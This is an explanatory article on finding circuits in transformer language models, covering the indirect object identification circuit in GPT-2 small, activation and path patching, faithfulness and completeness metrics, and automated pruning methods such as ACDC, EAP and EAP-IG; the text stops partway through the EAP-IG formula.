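# Circuit discovery by activation patching: how circuits are pruned from language models, and what they explain

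## Circuits as subgraphs of a transformer

Circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the part of a neural network's computation that produces a particular behaviour. The network is usually a language model, which takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. The behaviour is narrow, such as predicting "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Even a small model performs billions of multiplications and additions on that sentence. Researchers who look for circuits hypothesize that a small share of this arithmetic determines which name the model predicts, and that they can find it by removing pieces of the model and measuring how the answer changes.

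The idea began with image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a vision network called InceptionV1 and argued that the connections between its neurons form algorithms a person can understand. For example, some neurons respond to curves at a given angle, and their weights from simpler curve detectors are strongly positive along the shape of the curve. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph", meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity that stands for something, such as a curve. They presented this as a speculative claim.

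Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended the programme to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, starting with toy models of at most two layers. They compared the work to turning a compiled program back into source code, and hoped it would help explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two more specific reasons for wanting circuits: they may expose reasoning steps that never appear in a model's written output, and they offer places to intervene and steer the model. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is more guarded. It points out that most discovery methods account for a single output token, that the explanations are often incomplete, and that finding a mechanism does not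 guarantee control over the behaviour.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model family used in much circuit research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. From there on, the model keeps one vector for each position in the text, and every later component adds to this running sum, called the residual stream.

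Two kinds of component add to the stream. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each of those positions. It then uses the weights to average the positions' "value" vectors and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. At the final "to" of the example sentence, a head might place most of its weight on "Mary" and so bring information about that name to the position where the model predicts the next word.

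A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and projects the result back down. The coordinates in the larger space are the layer's neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention usually routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

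A transformer has many layers, each consisting of several heads in parallel followed by one MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

### From a running sum to a graph

Because each component only ever adds to the stream, the vector that reaches the unembedding is a plain sum:

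final stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A head in layer 9 reads from the residual stream, which at that point is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP layer in layers 1 to 8, each still present as a separate term. Without a residual stream, layer 9 would receive only the output of layer 8. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Information written to it stays there until a later component cancels it by writing its negative.

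*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum to represent the model as a graph. The nodes are the input embedding, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. Each node has an edge to every later node, except that heads in the same layer aren't connected because they run in parallel. The graph is very dense. For GPT-2 small, it has 158 nodes (the input, 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the output), and a head in layer 5 already has 53 incoming edges, one from the input and 13 from each of the four layers below. The whole graph has 11,611 edges, or 32,491 if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately.

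An edge in this graph is one term in one component's input. A researcher can therefore delete or alter that term for one component while leaving it in place for the others, and so prune the model one connection at a time.

This picture is approximate because a step called layer normalisation rescales the stream before each component reads it. The scaling factor depends on the whole sum, so removing one term slightly changes the size of the rest. Most authors fold what they can of this step into the neighbouring weights and leave it out of the graph.

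The choice of nodes is also a convention. Arora and colleagues use individual MLP neurons and treat the same neuron at two positions in the text as two nodes. Others use learned features, because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues, for example, found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A graph with finer nodes can describe a model's computation in more detail, but it is far larger.

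### What counts as a task

In circuit research, a task is a set of prompts, an expected answer for each, and a score. The best-known task is indirect object identification (IOI), which comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* fills 15 sentence templates, like the one about Mary and John, with random names, places and objects. The right answer is always the name that appears only once.

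Their main score is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts, although the right name's average probability was only 49%.

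The logit difference is popular because it works well with the additive stream. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that it is a mostly linear function of the stream, so it can be divided up among components, and that it is unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally. Probabilities are less convenient because the same contribution from a component can change them by different amounts. Adding 1 to the logit difference raises the right name's share of the two names' combined probability from 50% to 73%, but if the share is already 95%, it rises only to 98%.

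Arora and colleagues work with subject-verb agreement. The model should follow "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". A harder version puts a distracting noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must still be singular. They use 300 pairs of such prompts to find a circuit and hold out 40 more to test it.

A circuit explains behaviour on the prompts that define its task, and small changes to those prompts can change that behaviour considerably. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name a second time, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 23% of the time. Some of the heads they had studied attended to the extra mention, a behaviour their analysis had not covered.

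### Circuits and the three criteria

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that researchers claim accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and its main parts work in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads use that signal to steer attention away from "John". The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout, so their circuit covers only the attention heads.

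Barez and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term "circuit". A capability circuit should reproduce a behaviour across a whole dataset, as the IOI circuit does, whereas a query-level circuit traces how the model reached its answer to one prompt.

To run a circuit by itself, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing each excluded part's output with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt. They can then judge the circuit by Wang and colleagues' three criteria. **Faithfulness** means that the circuit alone performs like the full model. **Completeness** means that it contains everything the model uses for the task. **Minimality** means that it contains no unnecessary parts.

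Faithfulness now usually takes the form of a ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

The fully ablated score is what remains when every node has been replaced, and it serves as the zero point. Completeness, in the version that Arora and colleagues use, has the same denominator but runs the opposite experiment. One ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model:

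completeness = (score with only the circuit ablated − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3, and the model without the circuit 1.2. Faithfulness is then 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers four fifths of the behaviour. Completeness is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2, so a fifth of the behaviour remains without the circuit.

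Faithfulness depends on the score of the fully ablated model, which serves as the zero point. If that score were 2.0, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of only 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. Their circuit's score fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so they report that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because GPT-2 small has heads that make the correct name less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. Researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness, since the result depends on the kind of ablation.

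A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still omit half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical parallel circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure a faithfulness of 1. Ablating that circuit reveals the omission, because the other circuit still produces the answer.

Their definition of completeness is stricter than the ratio. It requires the circuit and the full model to have similar scores after *any* subset of the circuit's nodes is removed from both, whereas the ratio covers only the removal of the entire circuit. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they had to sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the two scores. They also searched for the largest gap by building up subsets node by node, and found a gap of 3.09, which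 is 87% of the model's original score.

A test for minimality must also account for redundancy. In the imaginary model, deleting a node from one of the twin circuits changes nothing while the other still works, even though the node is part of a working circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore count a node as necessary if removing it changes the score once some set of other nodes has been removed. Every head in the IOI circuit passed this test, though some changed the score by little more than 1% of the original.

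Authors use these words inconsistently. Yao and colleagues use "completeness" for a circuit's ability to reproduce the model's behaviour on its own, which most others call faithfulness, and in their usage a high value is good. In work on attribution methods, "completeness" has a third meaning: the scores given to the parts add up to the total.

### Reading what a component writes

Once a head is known to belong to a circuit, researchers still have to work out what it does. One method that takes little compute is to use the unembedding matrix to translate the model's internal vectors into tokens. The 2020 post *interpreting GPT* introduced the **logit lens**, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as though the model had stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2, the early layers often give nonsense, the middle layers give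 a plausible guess, and the later layers refine it. After "model with 175", the intermediate guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, while the actual text continued with "billion". The post suggests that the method works because each layer adds to the stream, which tends to keep the vectors in the same format across layers.

That format is not guaranteed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and proposed learning a separate translation for each layer. Barez and colleagues add that both the logit lens and the tuned lens are correlational, so the model may not use the information they decode from the residual stream.

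**Direct logit attribution** applies the same dictionary to a single component's output. Since the final stream is a sum, each term makes its own contribution to every logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the version for a logit difference, which for the IOI example reads:

contribution of a component = its output · (unembedding vector for "Mary" − unembedding vector for "John")

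The dot stands for the inner product. If a head's output has an inner product of 2.1 with the vector for "Mary" and 0.6 with the vector for "John", the head contributes 1.5 to the logit difference. The contributions of all the components add up to the model's actual score, provided one holds the final normalisation factor at its value from the original run, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) does.

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by intervening on the model, then used the unembedding in this way to check that they copy names. The more one of these heads attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81. Yao and colleagues likewise normalise each node's output and multiply it by the unembedding to see which tokens the node promotes.

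Direct attribution misses any effect a component has through other components. The S-inhibition heads affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend, so their output need not point towards either name. A ranking by direct contribution could therefore place them near the bottom, even though the circuit depends on them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that applies the method to reward models, also calls it "purely observational". It describes what a component wrote on one run of the model, which can be quite different from the effect of changing that component.

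## Measuring a component by replacing its activation

Activation patching measures the effect of changing a component. Researchers run the model again, replace the component's activation with its value from a different run, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. Any change in the answer is an effect of that replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most circuit discovery methods build on this technique.

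### One patching experiment

The experiment needs two prompts. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes the correct next word "John". Both prompts must have the same number of tokens because the researcher copies activations position by position. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models process damaged inputs, patches only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, leaving out those with missing or extra words.

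The score in every run is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". With invented numbers, the three runs might go like this:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the clean prompt and scores 3. The researcher stores its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads the corrupted prompt and scores −3.
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one attention head in layer 8 with the stored output from the clean run. All later layers read the altered residual stream. The score is now 1.

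The result is easier to compare across prompts as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

share restored = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score) = (1 + 3) / (3 + 3) ≈ 0.67

So this one head restores two thirds of the difference between the prompts. Repeating the patched run for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads shows which heads matter. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also uses the formula to check the code, by patching the output of the last layer at the position where the model answers. The share must then be exactly 1, since only the final read-out follows.

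A share of 0.67 is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A patch that only removed the model's ability to tell the names apart would bring the logit difference to 0, and the formula would count this as restoring half of the behaviour. The rise from −3 to 1 could also come entirely from a lower logit for "John", with no increase for "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise also looking at the two logits separately.

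### Why the direction matters

The experiment above put a clean value into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. The reverse, noising, puts the head's corrupted value into the clean run. If this lowers the score from 3 to 2, the share lost is (3 − 2) / 6, or about 0.17, whereas denoising the same head restored 0.67.

Denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is *necessary* to keep it. The two methods can give different results when several heads carry the same information, because any one of them may be sufficient and none necessary.

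Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two imaginary circuits in which components A and B feed a third component, C. In the first, C works only if A *and* B both work. Restoring A in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in the clean run breaks the behaviour. In the second, C works if A *or* B works, so restoring A is enough to restore the behaviour, and corrupting A does no harm because B still works. A researcher who only restores or only corrupts components, one at a time, will therefore miss A and B in one of these circuits. According to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), patching single components cannot detect some interactions at all.

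A clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of all the clean computation before it, so denoising can succeed without restoring earlier components. In another of their toy examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit for "Prize" in response to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone in a run on random words brings back "Prize", even though the early head still receives the wrong word. Noising shows that the neuron, the head and both word embeddings are all necessary. A successful denoising experiment finds a cross-section through the circuit and may miss the components upstream of that cross-section.

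### What to put in a component's place

Noising is one way to ablate a component. The simplest alternative is **zero ablation**, which sets the component's output to zero. It needs no second prompt, and the *reward-lens* library recommends it only when no contrasting prompt is available. But zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may use a head's usual output as a constant, so removing it can disrupt them even if the head contributes nothing specific to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

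Wang and colleagues chose **mean ablation**, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. The average keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what varies, so the choice of prompts determines what the ablation removes. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name has occurred twice, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to work out. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". They also averaged within each sentence template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

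**Resampling ablation** replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. The replacement is therefore a vector the model has produced, whereas an average of many activations may be one it never produces. This tends to keep the later layers closer to their normal operating range, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer resampling. However, the result depends on the other prompt.

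Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) show in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* how much the choice of substitute can matter. They gave GPT-2 small prompts like "The organization estimates that 40-", after which the model produces another number with a probability of 88.1%. That probability fell to 26.9% when they added random noise to the number in the heads' input, but stayed at 88.1% when they replaced it with a different number. Two heads, which they think help to recognise that the text contains a number, had a visible effect under noise and almost none under the swap. Whether those heads belong in the circuit depends on the behaviour one wants to explain. Including them would distract from an explanation of how the model chooses *which* number comes next.

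### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If both prompts are English sentences about a gift, the machinery that recognises English or expects a name after "to" will produce the same activations in both runs, and swapping them changes nothing. This is useful, because it hides hundreds of irrelevant processes, but it also means that each corrupted prompt reveals a different part of the model. The table adapts a list from Heimersheim and Nanda to the clean prompt "Mary and John … John":

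| Corrupted prompt | What has changed | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | who receives the gift | the identity and position of the right name |
| John and Mary … Mary | the two names, exchanged throughout | the identity of the right name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | no name occurs twice | the detection of the repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the names | every component that handles the names |

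They suggest narrow changes for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a finished circuit. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the same logic to letter counting. Its clean prompt is about the number of a's in "apple". One corrupted version changes the word, and another changes the letter.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured how much such choices affect the result. They patched the heads of GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John", as in the first row of the table, they found only one of the three name movers. When they replaced the first two names with random ones, they found all three name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads.

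Zhang and Nanda also compared word replacement with a popular alternative, which adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important words and needs no matching prompt. Earlier researchers had used noise to conclude that GPT models recall facts mainly in their early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once. They saw a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared with replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Restoring several layers together also usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than adding up their separate effects, and restoring single layers gave only a weak peak.

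Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never encountered in training. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a word replacement, they behave the same way but attend to the other name. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovers only about half of the logit difference, whereas under replacement it recovers all of it. This is good evidence that noise damages the mechanism as well as hiding the information, at least on this task. But noise doesn't always exaggerate. For addition and subtraction in the larger model GPT-J, replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did.

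*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) likewise found much lower recovery with noise than with neutral words on the same 30 prompts. But some tasks have no natural replacement. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) deals with this by setting the embeddings of a model's answer to their average values and then restoring clean activations at one position and layer at a time.

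### Choosing the score

The logit difference is the usual score, but some researchers use the probability of the right answer or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

KL = sum over all tokens of p_clean · log(p_clean / p_patched)

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

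Measuring a patch's effect by probability can miss heads that work against the right answer, as Zhang and Nanda found in the IOI task. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the right name. In the corrupted run, that name had an average probability of only 0.03. No patch can push a probability below 0, so no harmful head could score below −0.03, and the threshold for detection was −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so the probability score missed it, but the logit difference and the KL divergence both detected it. When the corrupted prompt contained three random names, the probability of the original answer was only 0.0005, and the probability score missed both heads.

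The choice of score can also change where an effect seems to be. In the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda compared the MLP effects at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower", with those at its middle tokens. The last token's effect was 4.3 times as large when measured by probability, but 1.2 times as large when measured by logit difference. A claim that the model looks up a fact at one particular token would therefore seem well supported if measured by probability and rather weak if measured by logit difference.

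KL divergence counts every departure from the clean output, whether it helps or harms the right answer, so a circuit can't score well simply by leaving out the harmful heads. The drawback, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, is that it also counts changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy is poorly suited to exploration because it changes only when a patch pushes an answer over a threshold. It also differs from how often the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. GPT-2 small almost always has that preference on IOI, but its accuracy is about 80% according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), presumably because some third word comes out on top on the remaining prompts.

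Both papers favour the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda add that computing several scores takes almost no extra computation once the model has run, and that agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one score.

### Following a single path

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for every later component. Suppose head A adds 1 to the logit difference directly and another 2 by changing where head B attends. Corrupting A lowers the score by 3, but we can't tell from that total how much of the effect goes through B. **Path patching** changes A's output only along a chosen route. Corrupting the direct path from A to the output would lower the score by 1, and corrupting the path from A to B would lower it by 2. In a real model, the separate effects rarely add up to the total this neatly because the layers are nonlinear.

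Wang and colleagues introduced the method for sender-receiver pairs. They record all activations on the original prompt and on a prompt with different names. They then rerun the original prompt, replacing the sender's output with its output from the other prompt and freezing every other head at its original output to block all indirect routes through those heads. During this run, they record the receiver's input. In a final run on the original prompt, they give the receiver that recorded input, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the change in the logit difference. The MLP layers are not frozen, so an effect they call "direct" may still pass through an MLP.

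Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths. Take a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, its output is

output = x₁ + f₀(x₂) + f₁(x₃ + f₀(x₄))

where x₁ to x₄ are four copies of the same input, one for each path through the model. To test whether f₁ makes any use of f₀, one replaces x₄ with a different input and leaves the other three copies alone. If the output hardly changes, that path is unimportant on those inputs. A hypothesis about a circuit then becomes a list of important paths. The researcher feeds a different input to all the others and calculates

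proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unlisted paths replaced) / (average change with all paths replaced)

They applied this to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Newport Folk" and later "Newport" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Folk". In the standard account, an earlier head first marks "Folk" as the word that came after "Newport". At the second "Newport", the induction head attends to the marked word and copies it. This account identified the main route, but in a two-layer model without MLPs, its paths explained 28.2% of what two induction heads contributed. Adding paths for heads that attend to the current word and to several recent ones raised the figure to 55.2%. Also allowing for one induction head's tendency to repeat earlier words, whether or not the context matches, raised it to 73.5%.

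Like high faithfulness, a high proportion explained does not rule out that the listed paths omit redundant components.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, working backwards from the output. They paired each original prompt with a replacement prompt that had the same wording but three unrelated names. Heads are labelled by layer and head number, both counted from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

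Wang and colleagues began by patching the direct path from every head to the logits at the final "to". Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads, called name movers, attended mostly to "Mary". To test whether these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Corrupting two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference. These negative name movers reduce the logit of the name they attend to, possibly to limit the model's losses when it is wrong.

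Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Attention depends on the query at the final position, so they patched the paths from all earlier heads to the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect. Corrupting all four made the name movers pay more attention to the first "John". The four are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

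An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers' attention away from the name "John" or away from the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by patching in outputs from prompts that reversed only one kind of information. The logit difference fell from its normal value of 3.55 to 1.77 when the name information was reversed, and to −0.99 when the position information was reversed, which means "John" then had the higher logit. Position therefore matters more, which is hard to guess from the task.

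The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from somewhere else. Patching the paths into their values revealed two more groups of heads. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", here "went", and patching their keys revealed the previous-token heads that mark this word as following "John". Reversing the position information in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads produced at least 88% of the drop that Wang and colleagues had seen with the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

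| Type | Heads | Attention in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | signal that "John" is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" → second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
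| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" → "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" → "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |

The other eight of the 26 heads are backup name movers, which take over when the main ones fail. The evidence is stronger for some roles in the table than for others. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers' copying directly, but ran out of time to check how the duplicate-token heads detect a match. They call three of the heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) "fuzzy" because they also attend to other words. The MLP layers remain largely unexplained. Removing any single MLP layer after the first made little difference, but removing all the layers after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

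Using plain activation patching with word replacement and the logit difference, Zhang and Nanda detected only seven heads. All seven were among the circuit's 26, but only one was a name mover and one an induction head. They concluded that finding the circuit had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

This thoroughness takes a lot of computation, because each stage requires a separate set of runs for every possible sender. Someone also has to decide which effects are large enough to follow. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) replaced that judgement with a rule that heads whose effect exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations become the receivers for the next stage. It also discarded unpromising heads in advance, which reduced the computation needed for the search by 59% to 93%. Automated pruning of the whole graph applies a similar rule to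 individual edges.

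## Pruning the graph down to a circuit

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by deciding, after each round of path patching, which heads to investigate next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that several such studies had followed the same three steps. The researchers first chose a behaviour, prompts and a score, then decided what the nodes of the graph should be, and finally patched the connections one after another, discarding those that made little difference. The first two steps take judgement, but a program can do the third.

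No program can try every possible circuit, because a graph with 32,000 edges has 2 to the power of 32,000 subgraphs, so every method takes a shortcut. ACDC removes edges one at a time without revisiting earlier decisions. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. Edge Pruning trains an adjustable switch for each edge.

### ACDC: testing each edge in turn

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, needs a set of clean prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold τ. It works backwards from the output:

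1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation. Let H, the current circuit, be the whole graph.
2. Start at the output node and list the edges that enter it, those from the latest layers first.
3. Remove the first edge on the list from H for a trial. Run the model on the clean prompts, but let every removed edge carry its stored corrupted value.
4. If the trial raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
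5. Do the same for the other edges on the list, then move to the next node back, and continue until the input.

The test in step 4 is

KL(full model ‖ H without the edge) − KL(full model ‖ H) < τ

When τ is 0.05 and the current divergence is 0.20, an edge is pruned if removing it raises the divergence to 0.23, but kept if removing it raises the divergence to 0.30.

Working backwards saves effort because a node that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the answer, so its incoming edges can be removed too. The order of the edges within one node's list is more arbitrary, but it can change the result. On an induction task, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits when they went through each layer's heads in increasing order of index, although the index has no meaning in the model.

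Each test takes one forward pass over all the prompts, so a complete run on GPT-2 small can take about 32,000 passes. On 50 IOI prompts, with each head's query, key and value inputs merged, a run took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU. With the inputs separate, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

One of the test behaviours was the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On IOI with a threshold of 0.0575, it kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had reported. But it missed the negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit. These appeared only at a threshold of about 0.004, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained several heads Wang and colleagues had not reported.

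ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold when it used the logit difference as its score, which is one reason Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence. Searches that used the logit difference could also produce circuits that exaggerated the model's behaviour, scoring over 15 on IOI when the full model scored 4.11.

They also treated circuits from earlier manual studies as the correct answer and measured the area under a curve as τ varied. The area is 1 if a method separates circuit edges from the rest perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than. With each task's own metric, these scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46. In a third task, where a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, the choice of metric hardly mattered (0.98 and 0.97).

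The manual circuits may be wrong, so Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two small transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced removed edges with zeros, but it did badly when it used corrupted activations instead, scoring just 0.20 on the transformer that reverses a list.

### EAP: estimating every removal at once

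Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced ACDC's thousands of runs with a single estimate. ACDC tests each edge once, and doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the number of edges. Its running time therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, although the paper describes the growth as exponential. ACDC is still very slow in a large model.

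Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), relies on gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as one nudges each number in an activation. If that rate stayed the same all the way from the clean activation to the corrupted one, the effect of patching would be the distance multiplied by the rate. For an edge from node u to node v, EAP therefore calculates

score(u → v) = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the task score at the input of v, on the clean prompt)

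Suppose u's output has only two coordinates and changes from (3, 1) on the clean prompt to (1, 2) on the corrupted one. The difference is (−2, 1). If the gradient at v's input is (0.3, 0.1), the edge's score is −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5. EAP predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.5.

This is fast because v's input is a sum. Nudging any one term of a sum has the same effect as nudging the total, so all the edges into v share one gradient. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, computes the gradient at every node in one backward pass. That pass, plus one forward pass on the clean prompts and one on the corrupted prompts, is enough to score every edge in the model. Syed and colleagues then keep the k edges with the largest average scores, ignoring the signs, so edges that harm the right answer can stay in the circuit.

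EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is 0. This is the minimum, so the gradient there is also 0, and EAP would give every edge a score of 0.

EAP matched manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with the true effects of patching each edge and found only weak agreement (R² = 0.27). They calculate that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. The worst errors they examined involved edges from the input embeddings, where the true effect levelled off as the activation moved toward its corrupted value but EAP's straight-line estimate kept growing. They suggest using EAP to discard most of the graph and then ACDC to check what remains, a combination that did better than EAP alone on the Python task.

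Overlap with a manual circuit is a weak test, which partly explains the odd result that a rough estimate of patching finds better circuits than patching itself. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) examined the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0, so it performed no better than the fully corrupted model. The equivalent circuit for greater-than had a faithfulness of 51%. A circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still not work if it lacks a few crucial edges.

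### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient

Hanna and colleagues attribute some of EAP's failures to its reliance on the gradient at a single point. If the score happens to be flat around the clean prompt, EAP gives the edge almost no importance, even if the score drops sharply a little further on. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients, which other researchers had developed for measuring the importance of parts of a network's input. It averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

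score(u → v) = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (1/m) · Σ gradient at the input of v, when the model reads x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

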